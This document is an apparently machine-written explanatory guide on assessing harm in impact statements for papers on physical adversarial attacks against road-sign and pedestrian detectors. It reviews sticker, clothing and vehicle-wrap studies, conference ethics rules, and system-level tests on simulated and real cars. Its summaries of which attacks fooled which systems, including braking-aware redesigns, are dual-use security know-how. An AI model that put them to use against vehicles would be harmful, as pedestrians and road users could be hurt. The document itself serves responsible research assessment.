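# Impact statements for attacks on image classifiers: assessing harm to pedestrians and other road users

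## What attacks on image classifiers are, and what papers must say about harm

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "stop sign", usually with a confidence score. An object detector finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each one and labels it. Developers of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems use such models to identify signs, vehicles and people in images from a car's cameras. Researchers also publish attacks, which are ways of making these models fail, and many of the conferences that accept this work ask authors to discuss the harm it could do. This discussion is called an impact statement, though some venues call it a broader-impact, societal-impact or ethics statement. When an attack concerns traffic, the people to consider are road users, meaning anyone on or beside the road, including pedestrians,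 cyclists, riders, drivers and passengers.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini gives the example of a stop sign that looks normal to people but that a self-driving car classifies as a speed-limit sign. Most early adversarial examples were digital. Researchers altered the pixels of an image file, often too slightly for anyone to notice, and fed the file to the model. This would be a strange way to attack a car on the road, because anyone who can alter its camera's images has already broken into the car. A physical attack is an adversarial example made as a real object or light pattern that a camera captures, so the attacker needs access only to the street.

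Physical attacks on road scenes differ in what they achieve and in what the attacker must know. A hiding attack stops a system from detecting a real object, an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there, and others make it mislabel an object it detects. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's inner workings, which a black-box attacker does not. Researchers often start with the white-box case because it represents the strongest opponent. That makes it useful for building defences but a poor guide to what a vandal could do.

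### The stop-sign sticker study

The stop sign is the stock example largely because of one experiment. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier return "speed limit 45" instead of "stop". To a passer-by, the stickers looked like graffiti or street art.

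They ran two kinds of test. In the laboratory they photographed the sign from fifteen combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off to the side. They did the same with a clean sign, and computed the success rate as

(positions where the clean sign gets "stop" and the altered sign gets the target label) ÷ (positions where the clean sign gets "stop").

The denominator keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes from counting as the attacker's successes. In the second test, a smartphone mounted on a car began filming about 250 feet from the sign as the car drove towards it along a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier then labelled every tenth frame.

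The most effective sticker design made a classifier for American signs produce the target label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the sampled drive-by frames. A second design, which imitated lettered graffiti, worked from ten of the fifteen laboratory positions. The team also tested a similar sticker attack on a classifier for German signs, after swapping American stop signs into its data. That attack succeeded 80% of the time in the laboratory and 87.5% of the time on the road.

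These numbers measure component-level success, the share of images or frames in which the attacked model errs. Nobody measured system-level success, the share of drives in which the whole vehicle does the wrong thing, such as passing a stop line. The experiment did not use a self-driving car, so Carlini's version goes further than the experiment did, though it is fair as a quick illustration. Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that a vehicle would probably take a majority vote over several frames, so an attack that succeeds in both tests would probably work under common driving conditions. That is a sensible inference about recognition, but it does not show whether the car would then have driven through the junction.

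Several features of the set-up favoured the attacker. The team had built both classifiers to standard designs, and neither came from a production vehicle. The attack was white-box, and the team left open how well it would work as a black-box attack. They also cropped the sign out of every image by hand before classification, so the classifiers did not have to locate it. When they replaced the manual crop with a looser, partly random one, the share of images classified as the attacker's target label fell to an average of 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one.

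In the same check, the American classifier still returned some wrong label 90% of the time with the looser crop, and the German one did so 100% of the time. That is a reason not to dismiss the result, because it may matter little to a pedestrian whether a classifier mislabels a stop sign as "speed limit 45" or as "yield".

The 100% figure also includes some attacks that succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. From 15 feet, head on, the scores were 0.79 and 0.05. Each case counts as one success, but a system that used the scores, and not just the top label, might have treated them differently.

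A car has to find a sign before it can label it, but the 2018 study did not cover detectors. Lu and colleagues had reported earlier in 2017 that the detectors of the time withstood altered road signs. Eykholt's team responded in a follow-up note that an improved version of their method could fool YOLO, a widely used detector. The 2018 study is best taken as proof that physical attacks on sign recognition are possible, with success rates that apply only to two particular classifiers under favorable conditions.

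The paper discusses harm only briefly. It warns of "severe consequences" for autonomous driving, and the team says it aims to help others build robust vision models and to raise awareness of the risks. The paper has no section on societal impact and no estimate of how often anyone would be hurt or how badly, which was normal at the time.

### Where the duty to discuss harm came from

The push for papers to say more about harm came from computing in general and had little to do with adversarial examples. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), the archived version of a proposal posted in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues compared computer scientists to doctors who write only about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. The group had met through the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists.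 They proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative, and expect evidence and citations for them. Most papers already advertised their benefits, so in practice this meant asking authors to add the harms.

"Reasonable" was hard to define. As a generous first test, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant negative impact that has had significant media coverage. If research does more harm than good, they thought its authors should name the technologies, policies or other measures that could offset the harm. If even those could not produce a plausible net benefit, reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal, because public money would be funding harm to the public. Hecht and colleagues would still publish a finished paper, but would have the research community judge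 its members on the projects they choose, including in hiring and promotion. Under the original proposal, then, admitting that an attack on sign recognition could cause harm was not meant to prevent the paper's publication.

Hecht and colleagues argued that many uses of a technology are foreseeable enough, and that researchers already predict uses when they promise benefits. They were responding to the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. Their argument seems especially strong for attack papers, because researchers usually motivate these papers with the same accident that the attack might cause, as the sticker study did with autonomous driving. Researchers who use a danger to show that their work matters can hardly claim that they couldn't foresee it. The likelihood of the accident remains uncertain, and most of the effort in an assessment goes into estimating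 it.

A second worry was boilerplate, meaning stock paragraphs that authors copy from paper to paper. The group expected some and discouraged it, but considered even boilerplate better than saying nothing.

Two years after the proposal, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, adopted a version of it. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a "statement of the potential broader impact" of the work, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors were to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*) that NeurIPS would publish the statements with the papers.

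NeurIPS was less clear about whether it could reject a paper for a bad statement. In the call, the organisers reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its methods had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said "No" when asked whether it could reject a submission solely because of the Broader Impact section, but added that reviewers would check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately.

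The two rules are compatible if they let the organisers reject a paper for harmful research but not for a poor impact statement. In practice this distinction is hard to maintain, because a reviewer may learn of the danger only from the statement. That gives a cautious author a reason to write less. Attack papers had a further difficulty, because the immediate purpose of an attack is to make a system fail. The organisers presumably did not mean to exclude work that exposes a weakness so that others can fix it, but the call contains no such exception.

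Researchers whose work was very theoretical or general could write that a discussion of impact was not applicable, and NeurIPS supplied a sentence for this purpose. For applied work, it supplied opening phrases to fill in, even though the Hecht proposal, which it recommended as guidance, warned against boilerplate. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 10% of accepted papers effectively opted out.

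NeurIPS required the separate statement for one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the new program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They replaced the compulsory section with a compulsory checklist, which also covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. One item was whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts on society, but the question no longer covered benefits.

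The discussion could now go anywhere in the paper, but it had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact first, but didn't require it. Authors could therefore use the ninth page for another experiment instead of a paragraph about pedestrians.

### What the venues require now

NeurIPS has kept this arrangement. Under its 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors need no section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider potential negative effects. They may discuss these anywhere in the paper, within the limit of nine content pages. They must also complete the checklist in the paper template (NeurIPS, 2026), and NeurIPS will reject a paper without one before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers can take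 the answers into account, but a "no" or "N/A" is generally not a ground for rejection. NeurIPS publishes the answers with accepted papers.

The NeurIPS checklist guidelines on broader impacts distinguish work with a direct path to a harmful use from work without one. For example, an author who improves image generators might point out that people could use them to make fake images for a disinformation campaign, but an author with a generic method for training neural networks need not mention that it would let people build such generators faster. By this test, a new attack on sign recognition clearly needs a discussion of harm, while a general theorem about why classifiers err probably does not.

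Authors should also consider harm that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. These categories suit ordinary products better than attacks, since a sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign on a public road is both working as intended and being misused.

The current NeurIPS guidelines list several mitigations for harm that authors "could" discuss, including controlled access to models, ways of monitoring misuse, and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". NeurIPS (2022) used the same phrase about defences, but under those guidelines authors "should" discuss mitigation, so the current wording is softer. The current guidelines also set no standard for how well a defence must work to count as a mitigation.

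The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook contains a firmer rule than the checklist. Under the code, researchers should consider whether applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious real-world accidents. If so, they "should take concrete steps" to recommend or implement protection. Those who expose a vulnerability in a system should also follow its owner's disclosure procedures. For attacks on road-scene recognition, these two clauses probably matter more than the broader-impact question because they cover what researchers do as well as what they write.

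A paper can be rejected under the NeurIPS code of ethics. Reviewers can flag it for ethics reviewers, who advise but cannot reject. The program chairs can reject it "in extreme cases", and NeurIPS may later revoke a paper's published status if it finds a violation. The handbook also advises reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts. An honest statement is therefore fairly safe, and the serious risk lies in how the research was conducted and in omitting the checklist.

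Under its 2026 rules, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encourages authors to add an ethics statement if they think their paper raises questions under the conference's code of ethics. The suggested topics include potentially harmful methods and security issues, so an attack on a sign detector fits well. The statement is optional and can be up to one page long. It goes at the end of the main text, before the references, and does not count towards the page limit. ICLR also encourages reviewers to raise possible violations of the code.

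For 2027, ICLR requires a different section, in which authors disclose how they used AI. A paper on a sticker attack must therefore report any help from a language model, but it need not discuss the danger to pedestrians at a crossing.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) uses the term "impact statement". In its author instructions, ICML (2026) limits the main body to eight pages and automatically rejects papers that exceed the limit or reveal who wrote them. It refers authors to the call for papers for the policy on impact statements, which should say whether a statement is compulsory and what happens if it is missing. According to a secondary source, BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*, impact statements don't count toward the eight pages. The statement can also cover matters other than safety. In 2025, ICML told authors who used copyrighted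 data to address that use there.

This research also suits CVPR, the computer-vision conference where the sticker study appeared, and the USENIX Security Symposium. Each sets its own rules. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML differ on whether to require a statement and where to put it, so an author should check the call for papers for the year of submission rather than assume another conference's rule applies.

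### The steps of an assessment

None of these rules contains a method for working out how much harm an attack could do. Take an invented case. A team has designed a sticker that hides a stop sign at a pedestrian crossing from an open-source object detector at 70% of detection moments, a detection moment being each time the detector processes a camera image. The team could answer "yes" on a checklist after writing one sentence about possible accidents. To write something that a reader could check, it would need to take these steps, roughly in this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier:

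1. Describe who might misuse the sticker, how much publication would add to what that person could already do, and which road users would be in the way.
2. Trace the missed sign through the rest of the vehicle, to find out when a detector's error becomes a car that fails to stop.
3. Estimate how likely an injury is, and how severe it would be.
4. Check which defences would reduce the harm, and whether they still work against an attacker who knows about them.
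5. Decide what else to test, whom to tell before publication, and which code, data and designs to release.
6. Write the impact statement, with the assumptions behind its estimates.
7. Take the statement through review, where someone outside the team can challenge it and may ask for changes to the research.

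## Describing who might misuse the attack and who would be hit

A useful misuse scenario in an impact statement describes who would misuse the attack, where they would do it and whom a car would hit, in enough detail that someone else could dispute the claims with evidence. A reader cannot check a warning that the attack "could be misused to cause accidents", because it leaves out these details.

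Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) proposed asking what error the attacker needs, what they know about the model, how often they can query it, which changes they can make to the input, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The order matters because a defender who has seen an attack can train a new model on it.

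Assumptions about how an attacker may change an image range from allowing only changes that nobody could notice to allowing any input at all. Much of the research assumed something close to the strict end, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attacker would need to be that subtle.

For attacks on the road, authors should add the attacker's physical access, the cost, the risk of being caught, the object altered, the place and the people exposed. They also need to describe the publication's misuse uplift, which is the difference between what the attacker could do with the paper and what the same person could do if it did not exist.

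### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues applied this comparison to the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Each takes less effort and expertise than designing an adversarial sticker, which may fail on a model other than the one its designer used. People already knock signs over, and doing so works against every model, in any light and from any angle.

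They also argue that designers of self-driving cars have to build vehicles that stay safe when a sign is missing or undetected. Wind blows stop signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some undamaged signs. If designers build such vehicles, a sticker that hides a sign should do little harm.

Gilmer and colleagues criticised papers on defences, many of which promised security against tiny image changes, although no real attacker had to keep changes that small. Their reasoning also applies to attack papers that open with a crash at a junction. An author who cannot explain why anyone would put a sticker on a sign rather than cover it with a bag has not shown that the attack adds much to what an attacker can already do.

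The argument about missing signs is weaker as a reason to dismiss harm, because it describes what designers must achieve, while an impact statement has to deal with the cars people actually drive. Fallen signs are also scattered more or less at random, whereas an attacker can pick the junction with the worst view of the crossing. And a pedestrian who sees a bag over the sign has a reason to be careful, but one who sees a stop sign with a sticker on it may step out expecting the car to stop.

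### What a sticker can do that a bag cannot

Four common replies to the critique are that a subtle change may last longer, work on many cars, fool machines but not people, and be easier to deny. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept the first and last. How strong each reply is depends on what the attacker wants.

Drivers will notice a bag over a stop sign at once, and someone will probably remove it within hours, while a sticker that looks like graffiti could stay up for weeks. However, the sticker affects only vehicles with a vulnerable detector, while the bag affects every vehicle, including those with human drivers. If 2,000 vehicles a day approach the sign and one in fifty uses that detector, a bag that stays up for half a day affects about 1,000 vehicles. The sticker affects 40 a day, so it would take 25 days to reach the same number. In general, if a share *s* of vehicles is vulnerable,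 the sticker has to last 1/*s* times as long as the bag to affect as many. The sticker's longer life will therefore matter more if more cars come to rely on similar detectors.

The claim that a sticker works on many cars is weak on its own, because a bag over the sign works on all of them. But a sticker design is easy to copy, so once one person has made one that works, others can print it and put it on signs across a city, where the copies may last. The design must still work on the detectors in real cars. UC Irvine (2025) researchers tested whether such designs do in what they called the first large-scale evaluation of top-selling brands.

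When an altered stop sign fools only machines, human drivers still stop at it, so nobody has a reason to report it and only automated vehicles fail. Stickers are not the only way to do this. Researchers at UC Irvine also studied an object that looks like a harmless obstacle in the road, which a self-driving car may fail to detect and then hit. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that a machine cannot tell a small alteration from a large one, so the two matter equally to its security. If a small change is more dangerous on the road, it is because people are less likely to notice it.

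Deniability helps an attacker who has something to lose, because an investigator might mistake the sticker for ordinary vandalism after a crash and blame the car.

These points favour some attackers much more than others:

- A bored teenager who wants to see any car run any stop sign gains almost nothing. The bag is easier, and a design that is ready to print only brings the sticker's cost down towards the bag's.
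- Someone with a grudge against a robotaxi company gains the most. A car that drives past a bagged sign embarrasses nobody, but one that ignores a sign everyone can see looks defective. Here it matters that the sticker fools only machines, and deniability matters too.
- Someone who wants to injure a particular pedestrian would need a vulnerable car to arrive just as that person stepped out. Lasting longer improves the odds only slightly, and the sticker remains a bad weapon.
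- Someone who wants as many crashes as possible, and does not care who is hurt, would do better to knock over several signs, at least while vulnerable cars are a small share of traffic.

### Victim, invisible person or carrier

In all these cases, the pedestrian has done nothing unusual and is the victim of a missed sign, because the attacker has altered something other than the pedestrian. Other attacks involve the pedestrian directly. A hiding attack can keep a detector from finding the person, as with the T-shirts that Xu and colleagues designed. A pedestrian can also carry a pattern that makes a car detect something else.

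Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, studied whether carriers, here people in patterned shirts, could make an automated car stop for a nonexistent stop sign (an appearing attack). They used CARLA, a driving simulator, partly because a test on a real street could endanger pedestrians. They chose SimLingo because it was the only one of the 27 driving programs available to them that reliably came to a full stop at stop signs and drove on when there were none.

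The team removed the stop sign from a simulated junction and put pedestrians on the pavement nearby. The pedestrians' shirts showed a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and outline, with an adversarial pattern hidden in the picture. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture, or two wore half each, positioned so that the halves lined up in the car's camera. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. For comparison, the team also ran the tests with the unaltered flower and with plain shirts. They counted a success only when the car stopped completely while SimLingo was reporting a stop sign.

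Full stops in ten runs of each set-up:

| Shirts | One person, standing | One person, walking | Two people, standing | Two people, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two people walking in the patterned shirts achieved the headline success rate of 50%, but with so few runs, it is unclear how much the adversarial pattern added. The evidence that it matters is weak. If it added nothing to the flower, a gap at least as large as five stops against three would still occur about 65% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. For the comparison with plain shirts, the figure is about 14%. There is fair evidence that walking in pairs matters, since a gap like five stops against none would occur only about 3% of the time if the number of walkers made no difference.

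Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that anyone could print a camellia on a shirt and stop a car, perhaps by accident. Three stops in ten with one driving program is too little evidence for that claim, but the claim does bring back the question of uplift. Jason Carr, an Arizona man, needed no knowledge of machine learning to halt Waymo robotaxis. He wore a T-shirt with an ordinary picture of a stop sign, according to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. Carscoops, a car-news site, reported Carr's suggestion that the cars may have taken him for a construction worker holding a sign. If so, stopping was a sensible precaution.

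An unexpected stop mainly endangers the car's passengers and whoever is driving behind it, but the person wearing the pattern may also be at risk. In the simulator runs with two people walking, SimLingo reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run when they wore plain shirts, 1.6 times when they wore the pattern and 0.9 times when they wore the unaltered flower. A shirt designed to create a false stop sign therefore seems to have also made its wearers harder to detect. Nobody stepped into the road, so the experiment does not show whether the car would have hit them. An assessment that treats wearers only as attackers would leave out this possible danger to them.

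### Patterns that people wear for privacy

Some people who use these patterns do not want to harm anyone. In August 2026, the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates for police and other customers. He wanted to let people "opt out of being tracked", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The pattern was meant to stop the camera's software from recognising the Yaris as a car, although the camera would still record it. Swearingen had run about 31 million tests and said his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

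The demonstration took place at the Def Con security conference, and Swearingen said it proved the wrap worked. A fuller account in September reported weaker results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen put the threshold for saving a photograph at 75%. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

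A driver who cannot see out of the side windows endangers pedestrians and cyclists whether or not any camera is fooled. This is the most certain road hazard in the episode, but an assessment limited to detector errors would leave it out.

For licence-plate cameras, Gilmer and colleagues thought that an attacker would prefer a clear spray, a retractable cover or fake mud to an adversarial plate. These tricks hide only the plate, however, and Flock says its system can also identify a car by its make, colour, damage and roof rack, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. Someone who wants to escape that kind of identification has fewer simple options, so a published pattern may help them more than it helps a vandal at a stop sign. The same is true of a person who wants to walk past a camera undetected, because covering themselves with a bag would attract attention.

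Clothing that hides people from detectors puts its wearers at physical risk. The artist Simon Weckert has made a shirt that hides its wearer from YOLO, the family of open-source detectors that Eykholt's team also attacked. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) watched the box marked "person" vanish from a screen when he held the shirt in front of himself. Weckert could not promise that the shirt would work on the Berlin police cameras that prompted the project, because the police will not say which software they use. Swearingen's patterns have also gone on sale, and *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reported that 1,138 people had backed his clothing line by 4 September 2026.

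The reported tests used surveillance cameras and stand-alone detectors, so they don't show whether a car's own detector would miss these people or the wrapped Yaris. One reason to worry is that the file Swearingen extracted from Flock's cameras was, according to rawveg, a version of YOLO, and developers of driving systems also use deep-learning detectors. Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* gives another reason. It recounts that engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas had already made patterns that hide a person or vehicle from detectors, and that the institute warned of chaos if someone placed them near roads. However, a car may have other sensors, and it gets repeated views of a pedestrian as it approaches. The patterns may also work less well than their sellers hope. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool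 Facial Recognition Systems*, security expert Schneier (2026) saw no reason to trust such products without serious testing.

Better evidence that clothing can matter comes from tests of garments not designed to deceive a machine. Spivey and Watson (2024) tested automatic emergency braking on three 2023 cars, each driving at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. They varied the lighting and the mannequin's clothing, which was black, white, a reflective jacket or reflective strips. According to Planetizen's *Auto braking tech doesn't register reflective clothing* (2025), the Honda and the Mazda hit mannequins wearing the strips, and the Honda also hit the one in the jacket, while the Subaru stopped in most of the tests. Carsales' *Big problem with hi-vis revealed* reported that some systems did worse with the strips than with all-black clothing. These results show that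 a pedestrian's clothing can defeat the braking system of a car on sale and that the effect varies by model, but they do not show that a privacy pattern would have the same effect.

The impact statement for a paper on hiding people or vehicles should include willing users among those who could be harmed. People who use the attack to confuse a surveillance camera probably have not considered that it might also stop a car from detecting them at a crossing.

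### The sticker at the crossing

The invented sticker hides the stop sign from the classifier at 70% of detection moments. Its developers have to choose an attacker who would gain more from the sticker than from covering the sign with a bag. They choose a vandal who wants to film automated cars running a stop sign, because the sign must be visible in the film for it to prove anything.

| Question | The team's answer | Basis |
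|---|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | A lone vandal who wants to make automated cars look unsafe, does not aim to injure anyone and ignores the risk | Assumption |
| Knowledge | Knows from the paper which detector the sticker defeats, but not which cars use it | What the paper would reveal |
| Access | A few minutes on the pavement beside the sign, at night | Visit to the site |
| Cost | Under $50 with a printable design; far more if the vandal has to recreate it | Estimate |
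| Risk of being caught | Low; the sticker looks like graffiti and stays up for 30 days | Assumption, which the road authority could correct |
| Object altered | The stop sign facing one approach to the crossing | Chosen for the scenario |
| Place | A two-lane street near a primary school, with a 25 mph limit | Chosen as a plausible bad case |
| Vehicles | 2,000 a day on that approach, of which one in fifty uses the detector | Traffic count; the share is a guess |
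| People exposed | Pedestrians, who make 300 crossings a day, many of them children; also cyclists, the car's passengers and other drivers | Count at the crossing |
| Alternative without the paper | Bag the sign or knock it over, which affects every vehicle but probably lasts only hours | Comparison with Gilmer's examples |

On these figures, 40 vulnerable vehicles a day would pass the sticker, or 1,200 before anyone removed it. The least reliable figure is the guess about what share of vehicles use the detector. If one vehicle in a thousand uses it, the total falls to 60, and if no production car does, the total is zero. The team should report this range and explain how it would narrow the range, for instance by asking manufacturers.

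The team also cannot multiply 1,200 by 70% and conclude that 840 cars would run the stop sign, because the 70% is a share of detection moments and each car has many of those on its way to the crossing.

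## Tracing a wrong label through the vehicle to the road

A missed stop sign endangers a pedestrian only if the mistake gets through every part of the vehicle between the camera and the brakes. The detector gets a new image many times a second, and later parts of the system can make up for its errors. To say anything useful about harm, an author has to show how an attack's success against the detector translates into success against the whole vehicle, or explain why that isn't possible.

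Few attack papers have tried to trace a wrong label through the vehicle to the road. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for work on attacks that make a whole vehicle misbehave, and narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers. They excluded most of the results because of where they were published, so the ratio means little, but 21 papers is a small base for so many warnings about crashes.

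### What can absorb an error

A car approaching a stop sign at 25 mph, with a camera that records 20 images a second, travels about 56 centimetres between images. The detector reports only objects that score above a threshold. If it misses the sign in a single image, the car has about half a metre less in which to stop, so a sticker has to keep the sign's score below the threshold in image after image.

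A tracker then links detections from successive images into one object and retains that object through short gaps in detection. In one setting from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker picks up an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses, so it can keep an object through five missed images in a row. The same rule can also help an attacker, because the tracker never picks up a sign that isn't detected in four consecutive images.

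The planner chooses a path and a speed from the tracked objects, the route and any other inputs, such as a map or other sensors. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this stage can compensate for errors. The attacks tried to make a simulated car stop or leave its lane, using three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Some attacks misled the machine-learning model without moving the car off course. Two of the programs ignore the model's steering direction if it strays too far from the next GPS point on the route, and the controllers that turn a planned path into steering and throttle could also override the error. Attacks that stopped the car transferred between programs more easily than attacks that steered it.

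However, a GPS rule about direction would not help a car that misses a stop sign. The car would need a map that marks the sign. If the pattern on a shirt hides a pedestrian from the image classifier, a laser scanner could still detect the person.

The brakes set a deadline for all of this. A car at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*a* to stop. For hard braking at 6.0 metres per second squared and gentle braking at 3.4, that gives:

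| Speed | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

These distances leave out any delay before the brakes act. They show that a sticker matters mostly on the stretch of road between the point where the detector could first find a clean sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time. If the tracker picks up the sign on that stretch and holds it, the car will still stop even if the sticker fools the detector from then on. If the car misses the sign along the whole stretch, detecting it later can only reduce the car's speed at the crossing.

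Even if the car does not slow for a crossing on its own, it may hit nobody, because a supervising driver may brake, a pedestrian may see that the car is not slowing and wait, or the crossing may be empty.

### Five attacks and no missed stop lines

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran published sign-hiding attacks through this whole chain in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, which they describe as the first study to do so. They printed five altered stop signs, each paired with the detector it was meant to defeat, and filmed them at the roadside from 45 metres away down to 4. They recorded how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and brake control driving towards a stop sign, and randomly deleted detections to match the detection rates in the real videos.

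The attacks' component-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% and averaged about 45%. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, no attack made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it stopped reliably for a clean sign.

Braking distance explains this. One attack on YOLO v3, for example, had a component-level success rate of 53.1%, but it mostly succeeded when the sign was far away. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker picked up the sign in time for the car to stop.

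*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the finding that attacks with more than 70% misdetection can leave the whole system unaffected, and uses it to argue for tests on physical vehicles whose own decisions determine what they see next. The argument is good, but the 71.2% figure behind that finding is odd evidence for it. The attack targeted YOLO v2, an old detector that never found even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. Wang and colleagues calculated the figure by averaging the misses over all nine distance bands, including the five beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign is about 66%, so the sticker added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

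This attack came from Eykholt's team, whose original formula for classifiers had avoided the problem by excluding positions where the classifier also got the unaltered sign wrong. An author who reports component-level success should always include the miss rate for an unaltered sign.

The zero also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a later test at 35 mph, the team varied the tracker settings and the braking. With hard braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 still never made the car cross the line, but with gentle braking it did so in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. Gentle braking moves the deadline further from the sign, where the stickers work better. The comparison has no clean-sign runs under gentle braking, so some of these failures may come from the detector's ordinary weakness at long range.

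### An attack that takes the brakes into account

The team then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances where a detection still matters. Across the six combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for a clean sign, the redesigned attacks made it cross the line in an average of about 70% of runs, up from none. With YOLO v5, the rate rose from 10% at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment, to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

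Component-level success rates did little to predict this. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the attack on YOLO v2 that had no system-level effect. The detectors differ, so the comparison is rough, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would have picked the wrong attack as the more dangerous. The redesigned attack's effect also means that a finding of "no system-level effect" may reflect an attack's design rather than the car's safety.

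Results for hidden pedestrians were worse even before the attack was redesigned. Wang and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a pedestrian wearing the T-shirt from the attack by Xu and colleagues. They took detection rates from real footage to which they had digitally added the shirt's pattern. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and about 82% with the redesigned one. With the original pattern, collisions rose from about 7% of runs at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph.

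The published results give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt. They also are not estimates for a car with a laser scanner, because the simulated car relied on its camera to detect people. Still, an author whose attack hides people cannot cite the stop-sign result as reassurance.

### Four cars on a parking roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports UC Irvine's tests on commercially available cars from top-selling brands, rather than in a simulator. The team borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them towards altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs and one recognises both. The team tried three published hiding attacks, all under black-box conditions and each in two versions developed on different public detectors,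 which made 30 combinations of car, sign type and attack version.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of three drives. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

The published success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded. Results also varied widely around the 6.67% average. The observed rate was zero for most of these cars, but 100% for one car's stop-sign function under two of the six attacks, so the average does not mean that any given car has a one-in-fifteen chance of missing a sign. It would understate the risk to people at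 a crossing that this car model often drives through.

An attack on a stop sign counted as a success if the dashboard display had not shown the sign by the time the car passed it. Nobody tested whether a car would brake, so the results are evidence about a complete recognition system in a real vehicle, but not yet about whether the vehicle would run a stop sign.

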